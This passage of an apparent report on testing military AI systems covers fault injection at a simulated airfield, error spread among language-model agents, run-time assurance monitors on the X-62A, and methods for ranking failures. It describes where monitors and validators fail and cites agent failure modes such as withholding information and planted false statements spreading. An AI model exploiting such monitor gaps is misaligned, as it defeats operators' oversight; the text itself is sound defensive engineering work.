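| Fault | What testers do | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Block all labels but keep the connection open | How soon the tracker raises an alarm |
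| Delay | Hold each label for three seconds | Labels that end up on the wrong track |
| Stale data | Resend an old label with a new time stamp | Whether any part rejects it |
| Confident error | Change "drone" to "bird" with a score of 0.95 | Whether other evidence outweighs it |
| Bias | Lower every "drone" score by 0.2 | A gradual change in rankings that nobody notices |
| Lost link | Disconnect for a minute, then reconnect | Whether a backlog of old labels floods the tracker |

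Testers then choose where to introduce the fault. Changing the classifier's output label tests everything after the classifier, while smearing the camera lens also tests how the classifier goes wrong. Smearing the lens is more realistic, but testers can't be sure which error it will cause. For software agents, Richard and colleagues suggest using an STPA diagram to choose where in the chain of delegation to inject faults.

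The team next runs matched trials, repeating the same raids with and without the fault. Suppose the defence stops every drone in 180 of 200 simulated raids without the fault, and in 150 with it. A comparison raid by raid might show that 34 raids went wrong only with the fault and four went wrong only without it. The net effect of the fault is 30 more failed raids, or 15 percentage points. The four raids that went wrong only without the fault show that chance affects individual results. The injection software should also run in the fault-free trials, passing the data on unchanged, in case the software itself slows the link.

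For agents that query outside sources, a harness can record every reply and play it back in the next run. Richard and colleagues point out that this reproduces only the exchanges the harness captured. It also stops working once the fault makes an agent send a new query, because the recording contains no reply to it.

Finally, testers record whether the system detected the fault, contained the damage and recovered, and how the fault affected the mission. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a tracker may detect that labels have stopped arriving but still pass on old ones, or an interception may succeed by luck even though nothing detected the fault.

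Logging each interface shows where the errors stop. Suppose testers inject 100 wrong labels. The tracker stores 80 of them, 60 change the recommender's ranking, and 15 lead the operator to a wrong decision. The operator has stopped three-quarters of the errors that reached the console, and is doing more to contain them than the tracker and recommender combined. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of objects, and natural errors behave like the injected ones, this path leads to a wrong decision for 0.75% of objects (5% × 15%). The second condition is the doubtful one. Natural errors tend to occur on objects that really do look like something else, and those may fool the operator as well. (Planting errors for human operators raises the further problem of suspicion, discussed in the section on testing teams.)

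The design of one part can lessen or worsen the effects of a fault in another. Larwood and colleagues give the example of an output that flips back and forth after small changes in its input. The next part damps the problem if it responds only to clear changes, but may amplify it if it is equally unstable. At the airfield, testers could make a score hover around the tracker's threshold and count how often the top-ranked threat changes.

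### Graceful and abrupt decline

As a fault gets worse, a system's performance may fall steadily (a graceful decline) or show little visible change at first and then collapse (an abrupt decline).

Suppose labels arrive once a second during a drone's one-minute approach, and a faulty link loses some of them at random. In design A, the tracker keeps the last label and gradually lowers its confidence, and we assume that each extra 10% of labels lost lowers mission success by three percentage points. In design B, the tracker drops any object after missing five consecutive labels, and any drone it drops gets through. Both designs stop 90% of drones when the link works.

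| Labels lost | Design A: drones stopped | Design B: drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 87% | 90% |
| 20% | 84% | 89% |
| 30% | 81% | 82% |
| 40% | 78% | 63% |
| 50% | 75% | 34% |

Design B collapses at high loss rates because long gaps, which are very rare at lower rates, become likely. The chance of five missing labels in a row at some point in the minute is 1.4% when the link loses 20% of labels, and 62% when it loses 50%. A team that tested only the milder faults would choose design B. Testers therefore need to try several levels of severity, with extra trials around the point where performance starts to fall sharply. Losses on a real link would probably come in bursts, which would make design B collapse at a lower loss rate.

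Many systems have a degraded mode, a reduced way of working after a failure. The airfield might fall back on radar alone, with the operator choosing targets by hand. This mode needs full trials with crews who have had only their usual practice in it, since they may not have worked without the recommender for months. Switching into and out of the mode also needs testing. If labels come and go every few seconds, the console might keep changing modes and leave the operator worse off than in either mode. Testers should also check that the fallback is safe for the whole system, which was not true of idling in the Navy's drone-boat trial of May 2025.

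### Why a confident error is worse than silence

A simple timer can detect a missing label, so the tracker can mark an object as unknown if no label arrives for two seconds. But a wrong label arrives on time, in the right format and with a valid score, so it passes both the timer and the format check.

The wrong label can also outweigh correct evidence from other sources. Suppose the radar track alone makes the object four times as likely to be a drone as a bird. Without a label from the classifier, the tracker estimates an 80% chance that it is a drone. A "bird" label with a score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a bird. If the tracker treats the two sources as independent, the combined odds of a drone are 4 to 19, and the estimate falls to about 17%. The same label with a score of 0.6 would lower it only to about 73%. Because wrong labels do far more damage when their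 scores are high, testers should inject them at several scores.

Catching errors made with high confidence requires independent evidence, such as a speed check that doesn't use the camera. Such a check also rejects some correct labels, so testers have to measure both its false alarms and the errors it catches.

This problem is worse for language-model agents, because fluent text looks sound even when it is wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams of agents, reports that erroneous runs often finish without any error signal. Richard and colleagues describe a proposed architecture in which separate validation agents inspect every message between the working agents. They note that these validators would catch malformed or out-of-range content but would miss a well-formed message that is wrong.

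### How errors spread among software agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, produced the best-known catalogue of failures in teams of language-model agents. They developed it from 150 recorded runs, on which expert annotators agreed closely. The full dataset behind *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* has more than 1,600 runs from seven software frameworks. There are 14 failure modes in three categories:

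| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Ignoring the task's requirements; ignoring the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
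| Verification | 24% | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Richard and colleagues propose using the 14 modes as a coverage target for fault injection. Testers could take a correct message from a clean run and alter it to match one of the modes, or replay a failure from an earlier trial. To simulate "withholding information" at the airfield, they could delete the words "probably birds" from one agent's summary and see whether the planning agent asks what the contacts are.

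The catalogue has gaps that matter for military use. Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share a workspace, but two allies' agents would each keep private data and answer to different commanders. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), this separation makes some of the catalogued failures worse and introduces new ones. Three of the 14 modes (repeating steps, losing the history, and restarting the conversation) do not arise when each agent holds its own context. These make up about a fifth of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded.

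Another advantage of injecting faults into agent systems is that testers know where the failure began. Working backwards from a failed run is hard even for experts. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators who knew such systems well read complete records of failed runs and named the agent and the step responsible. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

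*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment of this type, in which researchers planted one false statement in the first agent's instructions and measured the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. In chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, the error advanced one agent at a time. In more densely connected teams, an agent may receive the same error from several colleagues. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, an agent that accepts the error from any one colleague with probability p accepts it from at least one of k colleagues with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 30%, the probability rises to 66% with three colleagues. The repetition can look like confirmation, although every copy comes from the same source. But a statement planted in an agent's own instructions carries unusual authority, so an ordinary mistake in the middle of a task may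 spread less easily.

### Do errors really multiply 17 times?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and giving each design the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. The factor was 7.8 for teams in which all the agents talked to one another, and 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator that checked the work before combining it.

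Kim and colleagues estimate the factor of 17 from the text the agents produce, as the extra work caused by coordination failures. It does not mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. They also report a simpler measure, the team's rate of failed tasks divided by the single agent's rate, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents succeeded at 46.6% of tasks, independent agents at 37.0% and centrally coordinated agents at 46.3%. Independent agents therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and centrally coordinated agents failed about as often as one.

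The independent agents in this study also never exchanged messages. Another program joined their answers together, so no error could pass from one agent to another, and "amplification" mostly means that nobody corrected the errors. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, the amplification factor by itself had no significant relationship with success. But this is weak evidence against the factor, because they assigned a single value to each design and so had only five values to compare.

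Designs with some form of cross-checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents made slightly more. But extra connections also introduced coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centrally coordinated teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had both a coordinator and direct links between agents. An airfield team that adds a link so that one agent can check another should therefore inject faults into the new link too.

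These studies mostly use tasks such as fixing software, answering questions from the web and analysing company accounts. In Kim and colleagues' set, the task closest to military planning is probably a game in which agents craft objects in a fixed order. In that game, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, the coordinated team did 81% better than a single agent. If this pattern holds, a staff might do well to divide intelligence collection among several agents but leave a tightly ordered strike plan to one.

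It seems unsafe to apply these findings any further to defence systems. Kim and colleagues note that their benchmarks don't include physical systems, several users at once or real-world feedback. The tasks also didn't require anyone to stop a drone in 30 seconds or deal with an enemy feeding false reports to the agents. The models have improved since, so the failure rates are probably out of date. The kinds of failure are likely to last longer, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) observes that many of them resemble the failures of human teams, which also occur in military staffs. Testers can use the civilian studies to decide which faults to inject, but they need their own trials to learn how often those faults occur and how serious the effects are.

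### Run-time assurance

Testing will not find every fault in a learned component, so engineers sometimes add a simpler, trusted monitor, an approach called run-time assurance. The monitor checks the AI's commands or the vehicle's state against set limits, and takes over or changes the command when the AI is about to exceed a limit. Engineers can then test the monitor most strictly, because it is small enough to analyse thoroughly.

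The monitor has to act early enough for a recovery to succeed. Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 100 metres per second, the monitor and its backup need half a second to take control, and the aircraft can then slow its descent by 30 metres per second every second. The height it loses is:

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 100 × 0.5 + 100² ÷ 60 ≈ 217 metres

If the delay is a full second, the aircraft loses 267 metres. A monitor that waits until the aircraft is 200 metres above the lowest safe height therefore acts too late, even though it correctly detects the danger.

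To test the monitor itself, a team can:

- replace the AI with software that deliberately gives dangerous commands, at many speeds and heights
- measure the delay from the first sign of danger to the recovery
- corrupt the monitor's own inputs
- check that the backup, or a pilot who wasn't expecting it, can take over from wherever the AI left the aircraft
- fly ordinary missions and count how often the monitor interferes without need

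Corrupted inputs deserve particular attention because, if the AI and its monitor read the same altimeter, one faulty reading defeats both. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of small NASA drones in which the assurance functions run independently of the autopilot they monitor. A monitor that keeps interfering with good manoeuvres is also a safety problem, because crews may switch it off.

Run-time assurance suits limits that engineers can write as numbers or strict rules, such as a minimum height or a ban on engaging any track that answers as friendly. It would not catch a classifier that labels a drone "bird", because that error breaks no such rule. Richard and colleagues similarly conclude that rules for blocking an agent's actions in advance work for limits on behaviour, but that a mission goal in ordinary language is too vague to check.

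### The X-62A test aircraft

The best-documented military example is the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. It can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and an AI agent can fly it while pilots on board monitor safety. In earlier mock dogfights, it flew against a crewed F-16. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said dogfighting was "the problem to solve" so that testing AI in the air could begin.

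The aircraft's main protection is a set of "safety trips" that predates its AI. The Air Current reports that these trips monitor more than 200 limits and that engineers first proved them in the late 1990s. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The core of this system stayed the same when the Air Force added computing power for machine learning in 2022. A team can therefore replace the AI many times without proving the trips again from scratch, as long as each new AI keeps the aircraft within the conditions that the old tests covered.

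Thomas's uncrewed aircraft had several such layers. It limited the agent's commands to a fixed range and disabled the agent if the aircraft exceeded a speed or height limit. The agent was also supposed to disable itself, and a remote pilot could disable it at any time. Testers should switch off each layer in turn and check that the others still work.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) plans a test of a harder case, in which a neural network flies a wingman behind a lead aircraft and a monitor prevents collisions. It proposes sending the wingman signals from a simulated lead aircraft, so that there is no real one to hit if the monitor fails.

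A newer monitor corrects commands instead of disconnecting the controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a week of X-62A flights with a method called control barrier functions. In its simplest form, the engineers define a safety margin h, such as the height above a floor, and require that

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant that they choose. If α is 0.1 per second, the aircraft may sink at up to 100 metres per second when it is 1,000 metres above the floor, but at no more than 20 when it is 200 metres above. The software changes a command only as far as this rule requires. A real aircraft needs a more elaborate version, because it can't change its path instantly. The X-62A's version adjusted the load on the wings and the rate of roll.

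The aircraft completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the safety limits. This is a good way to test a monitor because a skilled pilot can look for weak spots, but the AI agent the pilot was standing in for might find different ones. Even if the monitor worked every time and the test points were a random sample of flying conditions, the true failure rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. The points were presumably harder than a random sample, so the real rate may be much lower, but we can't tell that from the count alone.

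Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes two further X-62A test programmes from April 2026. In one, HAVE HEAT, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that in the earlier dogfights human operators locked on to the target while the AI flew. Because the sensor now feeds the agent directly, a false or stale infrared track can steer the aircraft. The safety trips would stop the X-62A from breaking a flight limit, but not from intercepting the wrong aircraft.

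The agent carried out 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company, which built the agent, does not report how many intercepts the agent attempted or how often a safety trip disconnected it. Without those counts, outsiders can't tell how much of the success is due to the agent and how much to the monitor and the pilots. They also can't tell whether anyone injected a false infrared track.

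In HAVE HOLIDAYS, the team installed an agent from an outside developer and tested enhanced rules for keeping the aircraft within user-set limits. Kohler reports the tests, but not how the rules performed. According to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), another monitor, used in Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion flights, assesses how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. A large mismatch would be a reason to distrust the simulated results even if the aircraft never came near a limit.

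An upgrade now under way will give the X-62A a new radar, more computing power and modern data links, adding places where a fault could start. Time on the aircraft is scarce. The Air Force had planned to choose three research scenarios for flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028 but received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

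## Which subsystem failures should be tested first?

A team at the airfield could list a hundred faults worth injecting, but it may get only 40 live raids in which to try them. In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, so testers have to rank possible failures. Engineers developed most of the published ranking methods to decide what to repair or maintain. These methods need some adjustment for testing, because the part that most needs repair is often not the one to test first.

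### Multiplying scores

The most familiar method is the risk priority number, which engineers usually add to a failure modes and effects analysis. They score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity (how bad the result is), occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to notice in time, with 10 the hardest). They multiply the three scores and deal with the failure with the highest product first.

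*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) gives an example of two failures that the scoring method treats as equally urgent because both score 120. One could kill somebody, but good checks would probably catch it (10 × 6 × 2). The other is almost unnoticeable to the customer and has poor checks or none (2 × 6 × 10).

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed", partly because it treats ranks as quantities. The scores are ordinal, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose a fault that could make the airfield's defence fire on a friendly helicopter scores 8 for severity and 3 for occurrence, while a fault that briefly freezes a console scores 4 and 7. Both score 5 for detection. Multiplying the three scores gives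 120 for the helicopter fault and 140 for the console fault, so the console fault comes first. Another team might label the same two severity levels 9 and 3, which keeps them in the same order. The products are then 135 and 105, and the helicopter fault comes first.

*A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers in Failure Modes, Effects* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) describes other oddities in the scores. About 88% of the numbers between 1 and 1,000 can never occur as scores, and the second-highest possible score is 900. Scores of 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations of ratings. One extra point of severity adds 64 to the score when occurrence and detection are both 8, but only 1 when both are 1.

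One alternative is to add the scores. This makes sense if the scales are logarithmic, so that each extra point stands for, say, ten times the harm or frequency. Adding the points is then equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. But the sums run only from 3 to 30, so a thousand combinations share 28 values, which creates even more ties. Ciani and colleagues found that none of the alternatives they compared solved every problem without creating another.

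In 2019 American and German car-industry groups introduced an alternative called action priority. Engineers look up the three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity and least to detection. In Barsalou's example, the life-threatening failure gets a high priority and the trivial one a low priority. The scores still depend on people's judgment, and with only three grades, many failures tie. Cruz and colleagues likewise sorted the failure modes of AI battle aids into low, moderate and high risk. This is a reasonable first step, but a team with 15 high-risk failures and 40 raids still has to choose among those failures.

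### How much control the software has

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, ranks ordinary hazards by severity and probability. For software, it replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) explains that the probability of a single software function failing is difficult to determine and cannot be obtained from historical data. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the 2012 standard with an update known as Change 1.

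A failure is "catastrophic" in the 2012 text if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. For such failures, the standard requires the following work:

| Software's control | Minimum work |
|---|---|
| Autonomous: no reliable way to detect the problem and step in before the harm | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
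| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards or an operator have time to step in | The same |
| Redundant: several independent safeguards cover each dangerous condition | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
| Influential: informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not require the operator to act | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
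| No safety impact | None specific to safety |

The airfield's recommender belongs much closer to "autonomous" than to "influential", though a supplier could call it "influential" because an operator makes the decision. An operator with three seconds for each proposal and no camera picture has little chance of catching a mistake. Testers can help settle which category fits by measuring how many wrong proposals real operators reject at that pace. The Department of Defense also tells programmes to reconsider these categories when older software joins a system of systems. For example, the airfield's tracker might need a new category once it receives a neighbouring unit's tracks.

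This approach is a sensible way to decide how thoroughly to examine each piece of software, and it doesn't require anyone to invent a failure rate. It is less useful for ranking failures. The Department of Defense cautions that the software matrix is not an assessment of risk. Most of the serious failures at the airfield could kill somebody and so count as catastrophic, a category that doesn't distinguish one death from fifty. The standard is also mainly about accidental harm, so it is poorly suited to failures that let an enemy drone through. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), which draws on a car-safety standard, adds that MIL-STD-882 provides "little definition on specific risk-rated mitigation strategies".

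### Importance measures

An importance measure quantifies how much a system's performance depends on one of its parts. To calculate it, engineers need a model of how the parts combine.

Suppose the airfield's designers have changed the tracker so that it can work with either sensor alone. Stopping a drone now requires the radar (which works 90% of the time) or the camera and its classifier (80%), and then the tracker (98%), recommender (95%), operator (97%) and interceptor (90%). If they fail independently, the chance of success is:

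[1 − (0.10 × 0.20)] × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 ≈ 0.797

The Birnbaum importance of a part, named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum, is:

P(success if the part works) − P(success if it fails)

With a working interceptor the defence succeeds 88.5% of the time, and without one it never does, so the interceptor's importance is 0.885. With a working radar the defence succeeds 81.3% of the time, and with a failed radar it still succeeds 65.0% of the time, because the camera can often cover for the radar. The radar's importance is only 0.163.

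Multiplying a part's importance by its failure rate gives the gain from making that part perfect. Rausand calls this the part's "improvement potential" in *System Reliability Theory*.

| Part | Success rate | Birnbaum importance | Gain if perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor | 0.90 | 0.885 | 0.089 |
| Recommender | 0.95 | 0.838 | 0.042 |
| Operator | 0.97 | 0.821 | 0.025 |
| Tracker | 0.98 | 0.813 | 0.016 |
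| Radar | 0.90 | 0.163 | 0.016 |
| Camera | 0.80 | 0.081 | 0.016 |

The camera has the worst success rate, but perfecting it would raise the system's success rate by less than two percentage points because the radar usually works when the camera fails. The interceptor and the radar both work 90% of the time, yet perfecting the interceptor would gain more than five times as much as perfecting the radar. A programme manager choosing a repair should also estimate the gain from the improvement engineers can realistically achieve, rather than from perfection, and divide it by the cost.

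Different measures can rank the subsystems differently. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined two for nuclear safety. Risk reduction worth compares the present risk with the risk if a part were perfect, and helps engineers choose improvements. Risk achievement worth compares the risk if the part has failed with the present risk, and helps them decide which parts to keep in good working order. As a ratio, risk achievement worth is 4.9 for each of the interceptor, recommender, operator and tracker, because the defence always fails if any one of them fails, so only risk reduction worth can rank these four.

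A team with no data can still get a rough testing order from the system's layout by treating every combination of working and failed parts as equally likely. For any one part, there are 32 combinations of the other five. The tracker, recommender, operator and interceptor each decide the outcome in three of those combinations, while the radar and camera each decide it in one.

### What the ranking can leave out

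In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US nuclear regulator, warns that several parts can matter as a group even when none of them matters much alone. For example, the airfield's two sensors each rank near the bottom of the table, but the defence has no chance if both fail.

Suppose there is also a 6% chance that one cause, such as a faulty power supply, disables both sensors together. The chance of success falls from 0.797 to 0.749 (0.94 × 0.797). Removing this cause would raise the chance of success by 0.048, which ranks it second, behind the interceptor (0.083) and ahead of the recommender (0.039). The original table had no row for it because it belongs to neither sensor, and a better radar and camera would not remove it. Testers should therefore give shared causes their own rows.

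The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also cautions that the results depend heavily on the scope and quality of the model. In the airfield's model, each part either works or fails, so a camera that gives no label and one that confidently labels a drone as a bird count as the same failure. But a confident wrong label can outweigh a correct radar track. If the camera gives no label for 15% of drones and a wrong label for 5%, and the wrong label always overrides the radar, then, setting the power supply aside, the chance of success falls to 0.760 and perfecting the camera gains 0.053. The camera then moves from last to second in the ranking, although its overall failure rate is still 20%.

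Engineers also have to decide which parts count as important, and the committee found that nuclear operators used different thresholds for this. It wanted the experts who make these decisions to see how the results change under other assumptions and methods. The airfield's team could do this in an afternoon by varying each guess in the model and noting which parts stay near the top of the ranking.

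### Parts that work badly

Many failures are partial. A classifier in fog might still label half the drones correctly. Functional dependency network analysis gives each part an operability score from 0 (useless) to 100 (fully working), and calculates how a fall in one score lowers the others. For a tracker that depends on a classifier, a simple form of the rule is:

tracker = the smaller of [α × classifier + 100 × (1 − α)] and [classifier + β]

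Here α is the strength of the dependence, which matters most for small faults, and β limits the tracker's score after a serious fault. Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 30. The tracker's score falls only to 92 if the classifier's falls to 80, but to 50 if the classifier's falls to 20. The tracker's score then feeds into the recommender's, and so on down the chain.

*Quantifying the Impact of Systems Interdependencies in Space Systems Architectures* (Guariniello, Grande and colleagues, 2019) applied a related method to a planned habitat for NASA's lunar Gateway station, divided into 27 subsystems. Fire safety turned out to be critical to the electronics that run the habitat, although there was no major direct dependence between them. The effect passed through power distribution and the crew's displays, so a list of direct dependencies would not have shown it.

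The method's weakness is that its inputs are estimates. Guariniello and colleagues used expertise and earlier literature to rate each dependence as low, medium or high, then converted the ratings into numbers (a medium strength became 0.4, for example). They think these levels are enough to show how the system behaves, but small differences in the final scores would mean very little. Defence testers can improve on the estimates by injecting a fault at several levels of severity and measuring the response. The ratings are then mainly useful for choosing which links to measure first.

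### What to test and what to fix

The table of importance measures treats every success rate as known. Suppose the recommender's 95% success rate comes from 19 successes in 20 trials, while the interceptor's 90% comes from 180 in 200. The 95% confidence interval is then about 75% to 99.9% for the recommender and about 85% to 94% for the interceptor.

Multiplying each part's Birnbaum importance by the width of its interval shows how much the uncertainty about that part matters to the whole system. The result is about 0.21 for the recommender (0.838 × 0.249) and about 0.08 for the interceptor (0.885 × 0.09). On present evidence, the team should improve the interceptor first because that would stop the most drones, but it should test the recommender first because its performance is much less certain.

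More trials are worth paying for only if they could change a decision. Suppose the programme can afford one repair, and each repair would halve one part's failures. If two parts must both work, it is better to repair the one with the lower success rate. The interceptor's rate is almost certainly below 0.95, so measuring it more precisely would not change the choice while the recommender's estimate stays at 0.95. More trials of the recommender could change the choice, because its rate could easily be below 0.90, in which case the team should repair the recommender instead.

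Decision theorists call the expected benefit of such knowledge the value of information. For simplicity, suppose the recommender's true rate is either 0.97 (with a probability of 80%) or 0.87 (20%), which averages 0.95. Without further tests, the team would repair the interceptor. If the true rate is 0.87, the defence would then stop 77.0% of drones, but it would have stopped 78.4% if the team had repaired the recommender instead. Knowing the true rate would therefore add 1.4 percentage points in one case out of five, or about 0.28 points on average, which is roughly three more drones stopped per 1,000.

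A real test is worth less than perfect knowledge because its results can mislead. With 40 trials, it is worth about half as much in this example, and the best rule is to switch to repairing the recommender only after five or more failures. If the trials cost more than the extra protection is worth, the team should skip them and start the repair.

In this case the trials are probably cheap, since the recommender can run in a simulator. If it succeeds in 190 of 200 trials, the interval narrows to about 0.91 to 0.98. The whole interval is above the interceptor's 0.90, so the team can repair the interceptor with more confidence. This assumes that the simulated tracks resemble real ones.

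### When the danger is a wrongful engagement

So far the unwanted event has been a drone getting through. The test order changes if the team is more worried about shooting down a friendly helicopter.

Suppose the classifier labels 5% of friendly helicopters "drone". The recommender proposes engaging 40% of those, the operator accepts a quarter of the proposals, and the interceptor hits its target 90% of the time. The chance of a wrongful hit is then 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.90, or 4.5 per 1,000 flights. The table shows what happens if one part stops protecting the helicopter:

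| What goes wrong | Wrongful hits per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 4.5 |
| The classifier labels every helicopter "drone" | 90 |
| The operator accepts every proposal | 18 |
| The recommender proposes engaging everything labelled "drone" | 11 |

The camera and its classifier move from last to first in the ranking, and the operator moves ahead of the recommender. The interceptor was originally first, but here raising its hit rate from 90% to 100% increases wrongful hits from 4.5 to 5 per 1,000 flights.

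The amount of friendly traffic matters too. At the ratio seen in Iraq in 2003, of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile, 4.5 wrongful hits per 1,000 flights would mean 18 friendly aircraft shot down for every missile. A team that ranked failures only by the number of enemy weapons stopped would miss this. Testers should keep a separate ranking for each unwanted event. Combining the rankings requires deciding how many missed drones are as bad as one lost helicopter, and commanders should make that decision, not the test team.

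### Failures that an enemy chooses

Natural failure rates are a poor guide to what an enemy will do. A paint pattern that makes the classifier label a drone as a bird might appear on one drone in 10,000 by chance, but an enemy who discovers it can paint every drone that way. For failures like this, testers should ask how badly the defence would do if the failure occurred every time, and how hard it would be for an enemy to cause it.

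In the airfield's model, the defence stops 79.7% of drones without interference, 65.0% if an enemy jams the radar, and 73.1% if an enemy blinds the camera. Suppose the enemy can do either, but not both. If the radar were protected against jamming, a sensible enemy would blind the camera instead, so the share of drones stopped would rise from 65.0% to only 73.1%. Testers should therefore attack the system again after each repair and let the attackers change their method.

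An attack can also do most of its damage to systems other than the one attacked. In *Communications, information, and cybersecurity in Systems-of-Systems*, Guariniello and DeLaurentis use functional dependency network analysis to study cyberattacks, separating the disruption of services inside the attacked system from the cascading effects on other systems. For example, an attack on a neighbouring unit's computers could send false tracks to the airfield's tracker without affecting the airfield's own equipment.

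*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommends comparing how quickly an enemy can find new ways to exploit a system with how quickly its owners can counter them. If an enemy finds a new exploit every 30 days and each takes 10 days to counter, the system is vulnerable about a third of the time. If each takes 40 days, the system is always vulnerable to something. A weakness that an update can fix overnight can therefore wait longer for a test than one that requires new hardware on every interceptor.

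### Harm that nobody can undo

Failures that lead directly to an irreversible step should be tested early, even if they seem unlikely, because the first one will do harm before operators can learn from it. For example, a wrong label does no lasting harm if someone corrects it before the interceptor launches, but after a mistaken order to engage, it may be impossible to call the interceptor back.

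It also matters how much time is left to intervene. For any failure, testers can estimate:

spare time = time until harm − time to notice − time to respond

Suppose a drone takes 60 seconds to reach the airfield, and the operator needs 15 seconds to respond to a problem. If the classifier stops sending labels, a timer raises an alarm after two seconds, which leaves 43 seconds to spare. If the classifier confidently labels the drone a bird, the operator may not notice its odd speed for 50 seconds, and the response then comes five seconds too late. The mislabelling should be tested before the loss of labels, especially as the 50 seconds is a guess that needs checking with real operators.

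Some of these failures are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly. For systems that could fail in these ways, Porter and colleagues suggest extending authority gradually, as with trainee doctors. The armed service first approves only the least risky function and supervises its use. Meanwhile the system records what it would have done with more authority, and testers use those records to decide whether to grant it. At the airfield, the recommender might start by proposing where to point the camera, while recording which objects it would have engaged without showing this to operators. The records would show its errors, but not how operators would have reacted to proposals to engage, so a simulator with real crews would still be necessary.

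A trial that could change a large contract should also take place before anyone signs it. If a test finds a design fault after a programme has bought 500 interceptors, it may be too late to save much money.

### Failures that nobody has listed

Every method described so far ranks failures that someone has already thought of. A team that spends all its trials on the highest-ranked failures will mostly learn about risks it already suspects. Porter and colleagues recommend creating live and simulated environments where autonomous agents and people can interact, so that testers can look for unexpected behaviour. They also propose a regular joint exercise for this purpose.

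Exploratory trials should vary the conditions widely and have few fixed scenarios. It helps to have the trials planned by someone who did not write the list of failures, such as an operator from another unit or a red team. A handful of live raids will mostly reveal common problems. Eight raids have about a 57% chance of revealing a failure that affects one raid in ten, but only about an 8% chance of revealing one that affects one raid in 100. The team should therefore explore in simulation too.

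### Putting the failures in order

No single method covers all these considerations, but a test team can combine them:

1. Write down each unwanted event and keep a separate ranking for each.
2. Model how the parts combine to cause or prevent it. Include shared causes, and separate silent failures from misleading ones.
3. Record the evidence behind each success rate, including the number of trials and whether the test conditions were realistic.
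4. Put failures at the front if they could kill someone, nobody could undo them, and there is little or no spare time. Do this even if the estimated probability is low.
5. Rank the rest by Birnbaum importance multiplied by the width of the uncertainty. Then assume that an enemy can cause each failure at will, and move up those that would be easy to cause and slow to repair.
6. Remove any test whose result would not change a repair, an operating limit or a decision to field the system. If the team already knows that a part needs repair, it should repair the part and test it afterwards.
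7. Use the cheapest test that could give a trustworthy answer, and keep live trials for questions that simulation cannot settle.
8. Reserve some trials for exploration, and update the ranking after each batch of results.

There is no formula for how many trials to reserve in the last step. A fifth seems a reasonable start for a new system. With 40 live raids, the airfield's plan might look like this:

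| Order | Test | Where | Live raids |
|---|---|---|---|
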